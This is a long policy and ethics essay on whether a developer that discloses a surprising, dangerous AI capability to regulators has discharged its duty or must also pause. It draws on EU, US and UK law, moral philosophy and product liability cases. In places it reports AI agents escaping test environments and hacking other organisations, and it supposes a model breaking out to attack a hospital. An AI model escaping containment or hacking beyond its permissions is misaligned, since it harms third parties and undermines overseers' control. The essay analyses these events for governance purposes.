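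Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request safeguards after an evaluation that raises serious concern. It can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

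The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to the market, so it doesn't obviously allow the Commission to stop a training run. A request for safeguards might cover training, since the article doesn't limit safeguards to release, but that reading is untested. A less confrontational option is for a developer to offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, which can then make them binding. A company that volunteered to pause training in this way might be unable to resume whenever it liked.

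The Commission is unlikely to act quickly. It says it will try technical talks with developers first and use its formal powers only if the talks aren't enough. Christoph adds that the unit for the most advanced models is small and that few independent experts could evaluate these models. He cites a report recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission's early cases against social media companies under another law, the Digital Services Act, produced no fines in their first year.

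### Whether EU law reaches internal models

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that a company keeps to itself. This matters because a developer can use a model for months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release. The copy of the Act in AGORA contains two relevant exemptions. One covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

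Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this an open question but argues that the Act covers most internal use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, or when people there use the system's output. It could therefore cover a coding agent that a developer's staff use in Dublin, even if no customer sees it. Testing the agent before anyone puts it to work would not be covered. On this reading, a surprising capability that testers find would probably fall outside the Act until staff start using the model for ordinary work.

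A model that employees use only for AI research might qualify for the scientific exemption, although research that improves a commercial product is hard to describe as purely scientific. If it does qualify, the exemption would cover the internal use that worries many safety researchers most, which is using AI to help build more capable AI. But if a model eventually goes on sale, the duty to manage its risks also covers its development before release.

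The Commission may soon have to take a position. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December 2026, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported at the time that some lawyers think the research exemption excludes that testing from the law.

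The Act is unclear about whether its exemption for testing before release applies when an agent breaks into a real company's computers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and such an agent has acted outside the laboratory. But the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape may not count. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", which suggests that legislators expected the rules to cover at least some accidents before release. A preamble can help a court interpret the law, but it cannot override an exemption.

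If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the Commission would have little power when developers first find surprising capabilities, though it could still act when the model reached the market. Even if the Commission won the dispute completely, that would not establish that it can order a company to stop training.

### The US order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead directs agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly rules out using this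 section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days come before the first release to selected partners, not necessarily before public release. They are also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. The order doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds the model alarming. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that officials have no veto and developers still decide when to release.

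This framework can cover a surprising capability that has caused no harm, and it can apply while the model is still being developed, earlier than most of the other rules. But the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered based on classified tests of their cyber skills, so a model that unexpectedly became good at designing pathogens would fall outside the framework unless it was also good at hacking. Because the tests are classified, outsiders may not be able to tell which models came close to the threshold.

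An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The difference could matter to defenders. At the rate open-source maintainers have fixed the flaws Anthropic reported, they would fix about 100 in 30 days and about 300 in 90 days, out of more than 5,000. Federal agencies can probably update their own systems faster than volunteers can repair code, but agencies often have to wait for someone else to write the patch.

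The order also tries to help with this by directing the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which ones are real, and decide which to fix first. Glasswing ran short of people for this work. The clearinghouse's contribution depends partly on money, since the order provides no new funding and tells officials to look for existing grants.

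Officials can also pressure a developer when they have no formal power over it. The White House reportedly opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, although it had no licensing system with which to block that access. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that the voluntary framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

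Such pressure can work faster than a court case, and officials can apply it to training or internal use as easily as to release. But a company may not know what would satisfy the officials, and the public can't see whether they are acting on evidence of danger or for some other reason. Officials also haven't promised to object if something is wrong, and they can stop objecting at any time, so a developer that relies on them has no guaranteed safeguard.

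### Britain's testing institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research body rather than a regulator. It can ask developers for access to a model, or for information about any capability at any stage, but they may refuse. It cannot fine them, order them to wait or block a release.

It does have technical skill, as its tests of Mythos Preview showed. But after it confirms a danger, someone else still has to act.

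This division of labour is common. The institute and the NSA have expert testers but cannot stop a release under these arrangements. The European Commission has that power, but few of its staff could test a frontier model. The chance that a government acts on a report, *q* in the toy model, depends on whether one body has both the skill and the authority, or whether there is a reliable way for separate bodies to combine them.

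### Getting a report to someone who can use it

A 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities is meant to provide that connection by adapting coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Dual-use capabilities, such as the ability to find software flaws, can help either attackers or defenders.

A finder, who may be a developer or an outside researcher, sends evidence of a surprising capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator collects reports, identifies the important ones and passes them to defenders, mainly agencies that belong to a working group for each kind of danger. The defenders investigate the capability and prepare a response before the news becomes public. They might secure vulnerable systems or develop new policy, while AI companies work on safeguards and cloud providers tighten security.

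In one of the proposal's examples, a developer discovers a hacking skill before release, and the government and AI companies use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar two years later with Glasswing, but it had to act as both finder and coordinator, and it chose the first defenders itself. In another example, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it easier to design a pathogen. There is no patch to install, so governments would track the danger and develop countermeasures gradually. Early notice is valuable in both cases, but in the biological one it may come years before an effective defence.

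The proposal would probably make a response quicker and more likely, but it leaves several difficult tasks to others. It assumes that good methods for testing models exist or will improve. It also calls for a more precise definition of a dual-use capability, because companies that can't tell what to report may send too much, to avoid liability, or too little. Congress would have to strengthen the duty to report and decide where to house the coordinator. None of the main recommendations would let the coordinator order a developer to wait, so the developer could continue its work while the defenders prepared.

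It also built on a reporting requirement from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The clearinghouse in the June 2026 order does part of the coordinator's job, but only for individual software flaws. The US government still has no single office that must receive reports of any dangerous capability and find someone to deal with them.

### Whether transparency should come first

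The gaps in the state laws are partly deliberate. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) explains why Anthropic thought regulation should begin with transparency. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous, but nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Detailed rules might have burdened companies while missing the worst risks. If developers had to disclose their tests and incidents, lawmakers could watch the risks emerge and then write rules to fit them. Anthropic therefore supported the laws in California and New York, and a bill in Illinois.

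Anthropic's record supports this argument. A law that copied its February 2026 thresholds would have missed the capability that alarmed people two months later, because the thresholds left out cyberattacks. But lawmakers don't have to predict which skill will emerge. New York's original ban on releases with an unreasonable risk would have applied to hacking, biology or anything else that could cause critical harm. The ban was vague, though, so a developer might not know whether a release was reasonable until a court ruled.

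From 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. A surprising capability that has harmed nobody usually isn't an incident, so lawmakers will learn little about such capabilities from this report. The state's Department of Technology must also give yearly advice, but mainly on which models and developers the law should cover.

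Amodei now thinks it is time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation. His main evidence is Mythos Preview, which he thinks proves that AI models have become strategically important to countries. Transparency helped produce the evidence for stronger rules, as its supporters had hoped. But California's law deserves only part of the credit, because Anthropic published far more about the model than the summaries the law requires.

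He compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for danger in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. To limit abuse, this power would cover only those four areas and come with protections against political favouritism.

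Under such a system, telling the government would be a much better substitute for voluntarily holding back a release, because the government could impose the delay itself. It would not substitute for pausing training, because the power to block covers only deployment, and a company could keep training a model and using it internally after the government had blocked its release. Amodei would require strong protection for the weights, which reduces the danger of theft, and he accepts that tougher rules may become necessary if AI starts to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

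If a regulator could block a release, testers would face the same pressure to play down findings as they do under a binding pause rule. Mandatory outside testing reduces this problem, provided the testers don't depend on the developer for their next contract. A regulator that can block releases therefore needs its own evidence even more than one that only collects reports.

### Bills before Congress

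By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, all of which would let officials block a dangerous model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models. They would also leave stricter state laws in place, unlike a bipartisan draft from June that would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

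Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. In the hospital example, an application left unopened by an overworked agency would have delayed the release. Requiring approval shifts the risk of neglect to the developer and its customers, who may wait a long time for a harmless model.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes a power to block but sets no binding federal safety standards. Its effect would therefore depend largely on whether officials were willing to use that power and could defend their decision without a standard to cite.

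The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would involve the government most deeply in a company's work. Government evaluators would work on site at developers, and officials could require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would affect training as well as release, which no current US law does. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

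A fourth bill would make reports much less important. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain warning signs. The pause would not depend on a developer finding something alarming first, though officials would still need information to tell which systems the ban covered.

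None of these proposals is law, and any bill this Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes strong AI legislation more likely. But President Trump would normally have to sign it, and his June order explicitly disclaimed licensing. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed at once, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, nearly three times as long as open-weight models currently lag behind closed ones at hacking.

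## When informing others moves a moral duty

A walker on a mountain path sees rocks coming loose above a road. If she shouts to the drivers and phones the highways agency, she has probably done all that anyone could ask of her. Now suppose a quarry company is loosening the rocks by blasting nearby. The company can give the same warnings, but it can also stop blasting. If it phones the agency and then keeps blasting, it has left out the more important part of its duty.

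A developer that reports a surprising capability has warned others of a danger it discovered, like a walker who phones to report a hazard. Unlike the walker, the developer also built the model and decides whether to build the next one. No government has a clear legal power to stop it from training, so whether disclosure is enough is, for now, mostly a moral question.

### Whether continuing to build counts as doing harm

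Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but they disagree about how to distinguish the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot thought a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to an injury, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. Someone who removes a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, which Foot called enabling, only allows harm, as does someone who fails to step in. Woollard, who develops Foot's account, asks whether a person's behaviour is part of the harmful sequence.

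The quarry company starts the sequence that leads to harm, while the walker fails to stop it. Whether a developer is more like the company or the walker depends on what it continues to do. If its model breaks out of a training environment and hacks a hospital, the developer started that sequence, and the harm didn't require any outsider to act.

Releasing the model doesn't quite fit any of Foot's four relations, because criminals start the attack but the developer supplies a skill they lacked. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as its own category. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. Supplying a dangerous skill seems at least as serious as removing a barrier, so a developer that releases the model has a stronger duty than a bystander would.

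Training a successor may hurt nobody directly, but it produces a more dangerous model that thieves could steal or criminals could later use. A developer might answer that a training run continues by itself once begun, so leaving it alone is only a failure to step in. Warren Quinn's work suggests a reply. He imagined a passenger on a train who sees someone tied to the track and could stop, but lets the train run on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought the passenger kills, even though he does nothing, because the train's motion serves his purpose. A company that lets a run continue because it wants the finished model is in much the same position.

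A developer could also argue that ending a voluntary pause merely withdraws help. People can sometimes withdraw their own help without doing harm. Someone who cancels a donation to a poor village allows deaths but doesn't kill. Removing a support can also be killing, though, as when someone pulls the lever on a gallows. The comparison with the donor fails because the village was in danger before the donor came along, whereas a pause protects people from the developer's own model.

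Sometimes a developer discovers the capability only after release, or after thieves have copied the weights. The developer is then like a woman who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. Nathan Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five drowning strangers instead, so having created the danger makes her duty to warn stronger than a bystander's. But she may not run over an innocent person to warn him. Her warning is enough because the man can leave the tea alone. It would not be enough if he had to drink it, or if she kept poisoning other pots.

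Developers often add that a rival would build the same thing anyway. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an assassin who shoots his victim knowing that a second gunman would have fired if he hadn't. The assassin plainly still kills his victim. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuse clears one person, it also clears the replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Rivals still matter, because a careful developer may be able to show that less harm happens if it keeps competing. But that justification has to be strong, because it is for doing something dangerous.

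Some philosophers reject the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who finds his cousin already drowning and watches, and argued that neither behaves worse. Rejecting the distinction doesn't help developers much, because it strengthens bystanders' duties without weakening developers' own. If only outcomes matter, the choice between disclosing and pausing depends on the probabilities and delays in the toy model.

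Another objection is that nearly everything people do may lead to unforeseeable harm. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is especially hard to justify, people should apparently do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is especially hard to justify only when the behaviour, judged beforehand, raises someone's risk. If she is right, the discovery itself changes the developer's position. Before the tests, the developer could perhaps say that one more training run put nobody in particular danger, but afterwards it has evidence from its own results that releasing the model puts hospitals at risk.

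All this supports treating a developer that continues development as more than a bystander, but that isn't settled. Woollard has argued that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that societies haven't yet established.

### What a transfer requires

Forward-looking responsibility is close to what Goodin's *Apportioning responsibilities* (1995) calls task-responsibility. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) quotes Goodin's test for whether someone has fulfilled this responsibility. The person must be satisfied that some process will bring the result about, check from time to time that it still works, and change or replace it if it doesn't. Sending a report may start such a process, but a developer that sends one and never follows up fails the test.

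In Van de Poel and Sand's example, the director of a public transport company is responsible for passengers' safety. She must hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected, but she hasn't failed if a storm causes an accident. They conclude that it is fair to give someone this kind of responsibility only if they know a workable way to get the result and can supervise it well enough to succeed in normal circumstances. Most of the conditions for passing a duty to a recipient follow from this.

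Telling someone about a danger can move a moral duty to them only if they understand the danger. A doctor can't take over a patient's treatment from a file with the test results blacked out. Anyone who read only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report was in a similar position on automated research, because the company included some of its doubts only in the private version. Understanding also takes skill, so even a complete report may be useless to an official who has never tested a model.

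The person informed must also have the authority to act. A railway inspector may know which line is unsafe, but if she can only write letters about it, the operator still has the duty to close it. Authority is also of little use without the means to exercise it, as the understaffed agency in the hospital example showed.

The agency that receives the disclosure also needs time to act on it. If the developer releases the model on Friday and a proper review takes a month, only the developer can prevent an attack in the first few weeks, so the duty to prevent it stays with the developer, whatever the agency does later.

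The recipient must also accept the task. Van de Poel and Sand argue that a political or legal task, such as a diplomat's task of solving the conflict in the Middle East, becomes someone's moral responsibility only when they voluntarily accept it, or at least accept the job that comes with it. An official whose job is to read capability reports accepted that work on taking the post, but a volunteer who maintains free software made no such commitment. Maintainers acknowledged most of Anthropic's reports, but in doing so they did not agree to fix the flaws by a certain date.

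A recipient who could easily prevent a disaster may have a duty to try even if he hasn't accepted it, just as a passer-by must help a drowning child whether or not he agreed to. But the sender keeps his own duty at least until someone agrees to help, because until then he has no reason to think that help is on its way.

These five conditions are hard to meet together. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, all five hold only 59% of the time. At 80% each, the figure is 33%. The real odds are probably better, since a well-funded regulator is likely to have both skilled staff and time, but a developer can't assume that a recipient who meets one condition meets them all.

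The sixth condition is that the sender must not keep adding to the danger. Suppose a factory has leaked solvent into a river, and a capable council agrees to clean it up. The duty to clean the river passes to the council, but the factory still has a separate duty to stop leaking, which the council never took on and could not perform for it.

Taken strictly, this condition is too demanding. The council might agree to deal with a small leak while the factory fits a new valve. Similarly, a developer could add some danger after transferring the duty, provided the recipient knows about it, agrees to handle it and can keep up. An agreement to guard against one model does not automatically cover its successor. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5 while maintainers were still far behind on the flaws the company had already reported.

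Van de Poel and Sand also suggest that whether a person must take on a responsibility nobody has given them depends on how serious and urgent the situation is, whether the person has unique abilities to deal with it, and how closely they are connected with it. By these criteria, the developer usually has the weakest case of any party for passing the duty on, because it made the model and often nobody else can switch it off.

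### Criminals and officials who act later

An attack on a hospital may require both an AI model and a criminal who chooses to use it after the developer has released it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people normally trace a harm back only as far as a later deliberate act that aimed at it, or a later abnormal event. Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law*, gives a reason for stopping there. If everyone whose help was necessary shared equally in a result, a student's success in an exam would belong just as much to her parents and her doctor. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that psychology experiments support both principles.

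A developer could use this argument about the criminals, but it applies poorly to the agency that ignored the report. Leaving a report unopened isn't a deliberate attempt to harm patients, and it isn't a later abnormal event if the agency was already understaffed. Honoré contrasts later interventions with weaknesses that existed from the start, such as a victim's unusually thin skull. In that case, people still attribute the injury to whoever struck the blow. An overworked agency is more like the thin skull, especially if the developer knew about the backlog.

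Even the involvement of criminals excuses a developer less than it seems to. Honoré discusses a competing view on which people are responsible for the type of harm whose risk they increased. Suppose a man wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker to go along a canal, and a passer-by throws the walker in. On this view, whether the man is responsible depends on whether the danger he created includes being pushed as well as falling. The scope of a danger is often unclear, but if a developer has reported that criminals could use its model to attack hospitals, such an attack is clearly part of the danger it described.

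Hart and Honoré's principle is also about attributing a harm that has already happened. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a school playground may not be the one who fires it, but he still has to go back and get it. If a model escapes and breaks into a hospital by itself, there may also be no later human choice to attribute the harm to.

### One report to four recipients

Suppose the developer of the hacking model plans to release it in eight weeks. The developer's staff already use the model and are training a successor. The developer could send the same full, confidential report to a rival, a testing institute or a regulator, or it could publish a version that leaves out the methods of attack.

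| Recipient | Understands? | Has authority? | Has means and time? | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Yes | Only over its own models | Yes, for its own models | Perhaps, for its own models |
| Testing institute without powers | Yes | No | Yes, for testing | Yes, for testing |
| Regulator able to block release | If it has expert staff | Over release only | If eight weeks is enough | Yes, if reviewing models is its job |
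| The public | In part | Only through elections | Very little of either | No |

A rival company that learns of a developer's surprising AI capability can test its own models for the same skill and delay any that have it. It can't do anything about the developer's model, so the developer keeps its whole duty. If the companies agree to pause together, each accepts a duty about its own model and neither takes over the other's duty. The developer's report may even add to the danger if it helps the rival reproduce the skill.

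When the institute agrees to test the model, it takes on the task of checking the developer's findings and becomes answerable for its advice. Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, rejects the common assumption that advisers bear no responsibility because someone else makes the decision. If the institute carelessly calls the model harmless, it shares responsibility for what follows. But the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and it can't decide responsibly if it does so in the third week and the test results arrive in the sixth. The developer also remains responsible for internal use and training.

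Only the regulator can take over most of the decision about release. The developer must still answer the regulator's questions, and must correct the report if staff find in the sixth week that the model is worse than they thought. If the regulator approves the release after a competent review, the developer can normally rely on that approval, unless it knows the approval is based on a mistake. If the regulator doesn't respond within the eight weeks, nobody has taken over the decision. The regulator has power only over release, so the developer still has to decide whether to let staff use the model and whether to continue training the successor.

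Telling the public moves none of these duties. It may satisfy a different duty, because people who can protect themselves from a danger have a claim to know about it. For example, a hospital manager who reads the announcement can disconnect an old system from the internet. The developer should therefore explain how people can protect themselves, as well as how impressive the model is.

### Sharing a duty without reducing it

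If two lifeguards at a pool see a child go under, each must make sure that someone saves the child. They can divide the work, so that one dives in and the other calls an ambulance, but each still has the full duty. If one is looking at his phone, the other can't stay in her chair and blame him afterwards.

An agency that accepts a developer's report gains a duty to prevent harm, but the developer keeps its own duty unless the conditions for a transfer hold. Compensation works differently because the payments need only add up to the loss, so any share the agency pays generally leaves less for the developer to pay.

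Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case that shows why a person's responsibility for a harm doesn't shrink when others contribute to it. Three people, unaware of each other, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two portions are enough to poison it. Each could truthfully say that the lake would have been poisoned without their portion, yet all three seem equally responsible. The same would hold if three developers separately released models with the same dangerous skill and any two of the models were enough to overwhelm defenders.

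Telling more recipients can make action less likely. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a single agency has a 60% chance of acting on a report if it knows that nobody else has it. If ten agencies receive the report and each assumes that another will deal with it, the chance for each might fall to 5%. The chance that at least one acts is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer that sends its report to many recipients should at least find out who is in charge.

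Thompson calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. His solution is to name particular people in advance to watch for weaknesses in how the organisation works and get them corrected. These people should be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because much of what they need to know comes from friendly colleagues inside. Applied to disclosure, this means that the developer should name someone to confirm that the recipient has accepted the task. The recipient should name someone who answers for carrying it out, so that two people should notice if a report goes unread.

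A recipient's failure can excuse the sender. Suppose a regulator with expert staff and a good record accepts the task, reports progress each week, and then makes a mistake that nobody could have expected. The developer may then be excused, like the transport director after the storm, provided it kept checking and wasn't adding to the danger. It is much harder to excuse if the warning signs were visible. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's error she didn't foresee, as long as she should have known that errors of that kind were likely. Similarly, a company that knows an agency has a backlog should expect it to miss things.

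### Whether an informed public has consented

People impose most modern risks on one another, and Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, argues that such risks therefore call for moral assessment. A surgeon can justify exposing a patient to the risks of an operation partly by explaining them and obtaining her agreement. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent essential in medical research (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, examines proposals to use consent in the same way to legitimise technological risks.

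A developer can't assume that people have consented to a model because they read about it and didn't object, since they had no way to refuse its release. A patient whose hospital runs vulnerable software can't refuse the release of a hacking model the way she could refuse surgery, however well she understands the model. If she keeps going to the hospital, that shows only that she needs treatment, not that she accepts the risk.

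Giving everyone a right to refuse would not help. Hansson (2006) objects in *Informed Consent Out of Context* that informed consent gives each individual a veto, which is unrealistic for projects that affect many people at once. One person could forbid the release because it endangers her hospital, while another could forbid the pause because it denies a useful tool to the people who protect his hospital. Such a decision has to be collective, and some people will have to live with a risk or loss they voted against.

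Disclosure can still change how a risk affects people. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* describes and criticises Oberdiek's view that a risk can itself harm people by leaving them with too few safe options. On that view, a warning restores a safe option if it lets a hospital disconnect an exposed system, but not if the hospital has no alternative system.

Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, raises an objection to the view that imposing a risk on someone is wrong because it reduces her freedom. If someone secretly points a revolver at a woman eating dinner and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber, her options afterwards are the same as before, so it is hard to see how the risk reduced her freedom. But few people would conclude that the gunman did nothing wrong. The objection therefore challenges one explanation of why imposing risk is wrong, and does little to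 excuse a developer whose risk happens to cause no harm.

Oberdiek's ideas about describing risks are more directly useful. According to another Jotwell review, the same risk can look large or small depending on how it is described, and Oberdiek thinks people have a duty to choose a description they could justify to others. Suppose a million people will use a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for a serious attack. A developer could truthfully report either that any given user is almost certainly harmless or that, if users act independently, the chance of at least one serious attack is about 63%. People near a vulnerable hospital could reasonably complain if they heard only the first description.

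### Leaving the decision to public authority

Since individual consent can't settle the matter, some public body should probably decide, and this gives developers their best argument for disclosure. The head of an AI company is unelected, yet she makes a choice for millions of people whether she pauses a model or continues. Pausing withholds the model's benefits from patients and defenders, and perhaps gives a rival in another country time to catch up, while continuing exposes people to danger. By reporting what her staff found, she gives the choice to officials who answer to voters and may know things she doesn't, such as how prepared other countries are.

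This argument is a good reason not to let companies keep dangerous findings to themselves, even if they pause. It also counts against a company holding back a valuable model for years on its own judgement. Van de Poel and Sand think people can take on too much responsibility. They describe a resident who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. Making the roads safe is the city council's job, so she might organise her neighbours or run for election.

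However, a developer is more like a haulage company whose lorries make the road dangerous than like the resident. The company has no right to redesign the junction, but while the council decides, it can slow down its own lorries without anyone's permission.

Leaving a decision to an authority also means waiting for its answer. A builder who applies for permission to demolish a listed house and demolishes it the same afternoon hasn't deferred to the council. A short pause leaves officials free to choose either way, but releasing the weights does not. Continued training is easier to reverse than a release, but it still leaves officials with a more dangerous model than the one reported to them. The argument from public authority therefore supports disclosure with a pause, at least until the authority has had a fair chance to respond.

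A developer might answer that legislators have already decided. New York, for instance, dropped a planned ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and required reporting instead. A company there that reports and continues is arguably respecting the lawmakers' decision rather than substituting its own by insisting on a pause.

This argument has some force, but lawmakers who decline to compel a pause haven't declared that continuing is always acceptable. Laws leave many wrongs unpunished because enforcement would be costly or the rules would be hard to write. Lawmakers wrote the general reporting rules before anyone had found this capability, so the rules are weak evidence of what they would want after reading a report about it. The evidence is stronger if they had specifically discussed the danger.

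A developer that has reported a surprising capability to an authority can't wait indefinitely for a reply. The authority may never answer, and waiting would then amount to a permanent ban that nobody chose. The developer would also have to consider people who lose out during the wait, including defenders who could have used the model. How long it should wait depends on how long a competent official would need to respond, and on how severe and how reversible the harm could be. If that time passes without an answer, the developer has to decide for itself, with the same duty to prevent harm that it had before it sent the report.

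Even a prompt answer may come from an authority that represents only some of the people at risk. An American regulator that approves a release is accountable to Americans, but a hospital in Nairobi may run the same vulnerable software, and its patients had no say in choosing that regulator.

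## Where law lets a warning replace stopping

American courts and regulators have often had to decide when someone who creates a danger may warn about it instead of removing it. The rules they developed in response to real injuries give warnings less weight than a developer might hope. Nobody wrote these rules for frontier models, though, and a legal duty can be narrower than a moral one.

### When a safer design exists

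The main guide to US product law is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. It binds courts only where a state adopts it. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". Under comment l to that section, a manufacturer that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place.

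The Texas Supreme Court applied this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) to a man who had ignored the warnings on a tyre. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. A prominent label prohibited this and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air, and Martinez didn't claim that the label was inadequate. But his expert testified that a stronger wire in the edge of the tyre would have prevented the explosion. Competitors had adopted that wire by the early 1980s, but Goodrich made this tyre with the old wire in 1990 and adopted the new one a year later. The court upheld the jury's finding that the design was defective.

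The manufacturer also had plenty of notice. In 1976 one of the two companies that later merged to form Goodrich tested the mismatch to produce evidence for lawsuits, and its records indicated that the tyre would explode. A developer that documents a dangerous skill and then relies on a published warning would leave a similar record of what it knew.

Goodrich relied on an older rule, comment j in the Restatement of 1965. It let a seller assume that people would read and obey a warning, so a product was not defective if it was safe for anyone who followed its warning. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether a warning can cure a dangerous design, describes an obvious conflict between the two comments. The Texas court chose the newer comment because people often fail to follow basic warnings.

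Warnings still matter under the newer rule as one of the factors a jury weighs, and the court said a product isn't defective just because someone can think of a safer version. Comment l also makes an exception when no alternative design is reasonable, in which case adequate warnings will normally be enough. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) accordingly describes warnings as a way to handle hidden risks that a manufacturer can't design away.

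### Telling an expert go-between

Most manufacturers must warn the people who use their products, but the makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices need only warn the doctor, who then has a duty to tell the patient what she needs to know. Lawyers call this the learned-intermediary doctrine. If the doctor fails to pass on an adequate warning, the patient can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, a California Supreme Court decision, Justice Groban (2024) says the main reason for the doctrine is that doctors, unlike most patients, have the expertise to weigh technical information about risks and benefits.

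Similarly, a manufacturer needn't warn a sophisticated user, such as a certified air-conditioning technician, about dangers that people with that training should already know. The law is stricter when the expert is a company that passes the hazard on to other people. The supplier may then leave the warning to that company only if it actually and reasonably relies on the company to warn them.

The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) concerned a broker that had arranged sales of an especially toxic form of asbestos to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. William Webb handled Johns-Manville pipes for a decade without a warning and later developed a fatal cancer. The broker argued that it had no duty to warn so knowledgeable a customer. The court disagreed and upheld a verdict that assigned the broker 18% of the fault and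 Johns-Manville 49%. A customer's expertise alone doesn't protect the people who later handle its products. Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on the customer to warn them depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the customer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could warn them directly. The supplier also can't ignore known signs that the customer may not pass on the warning.

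In practice, both doctrines depend on the go-between's power to withhold the product, though neither court named that as its main reason. An expert's knowledge of a risk protects other people only if the expert can act on it. A doctor who learns of a risk can prescribe something else, and Johns-Manville could have labelled its pipes or stopped using the material. For drugs, the Restatement makes this explicit in Section 6(d), which *Conning the IADC Newsletters* quotes. It requires a warning to health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If the manufacturer has reason to know that providers are not in that position, as at a mass vaccination where no doctor assesses each patient, it must warn the patients themselves.

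The patient's power to refuse also matters. Michelle Himes claimed that electroconvulsive therapy had caused her permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that the device's manufacturer had failed to warn her doctor of those risks. The evidence suggested that the doctor would have recommended the treatment even if warned. The court held that Himes could still show that the missing warning caused her injury by proving that the doctor would have passed it on and that a prudent patient would then have declined the treatment.

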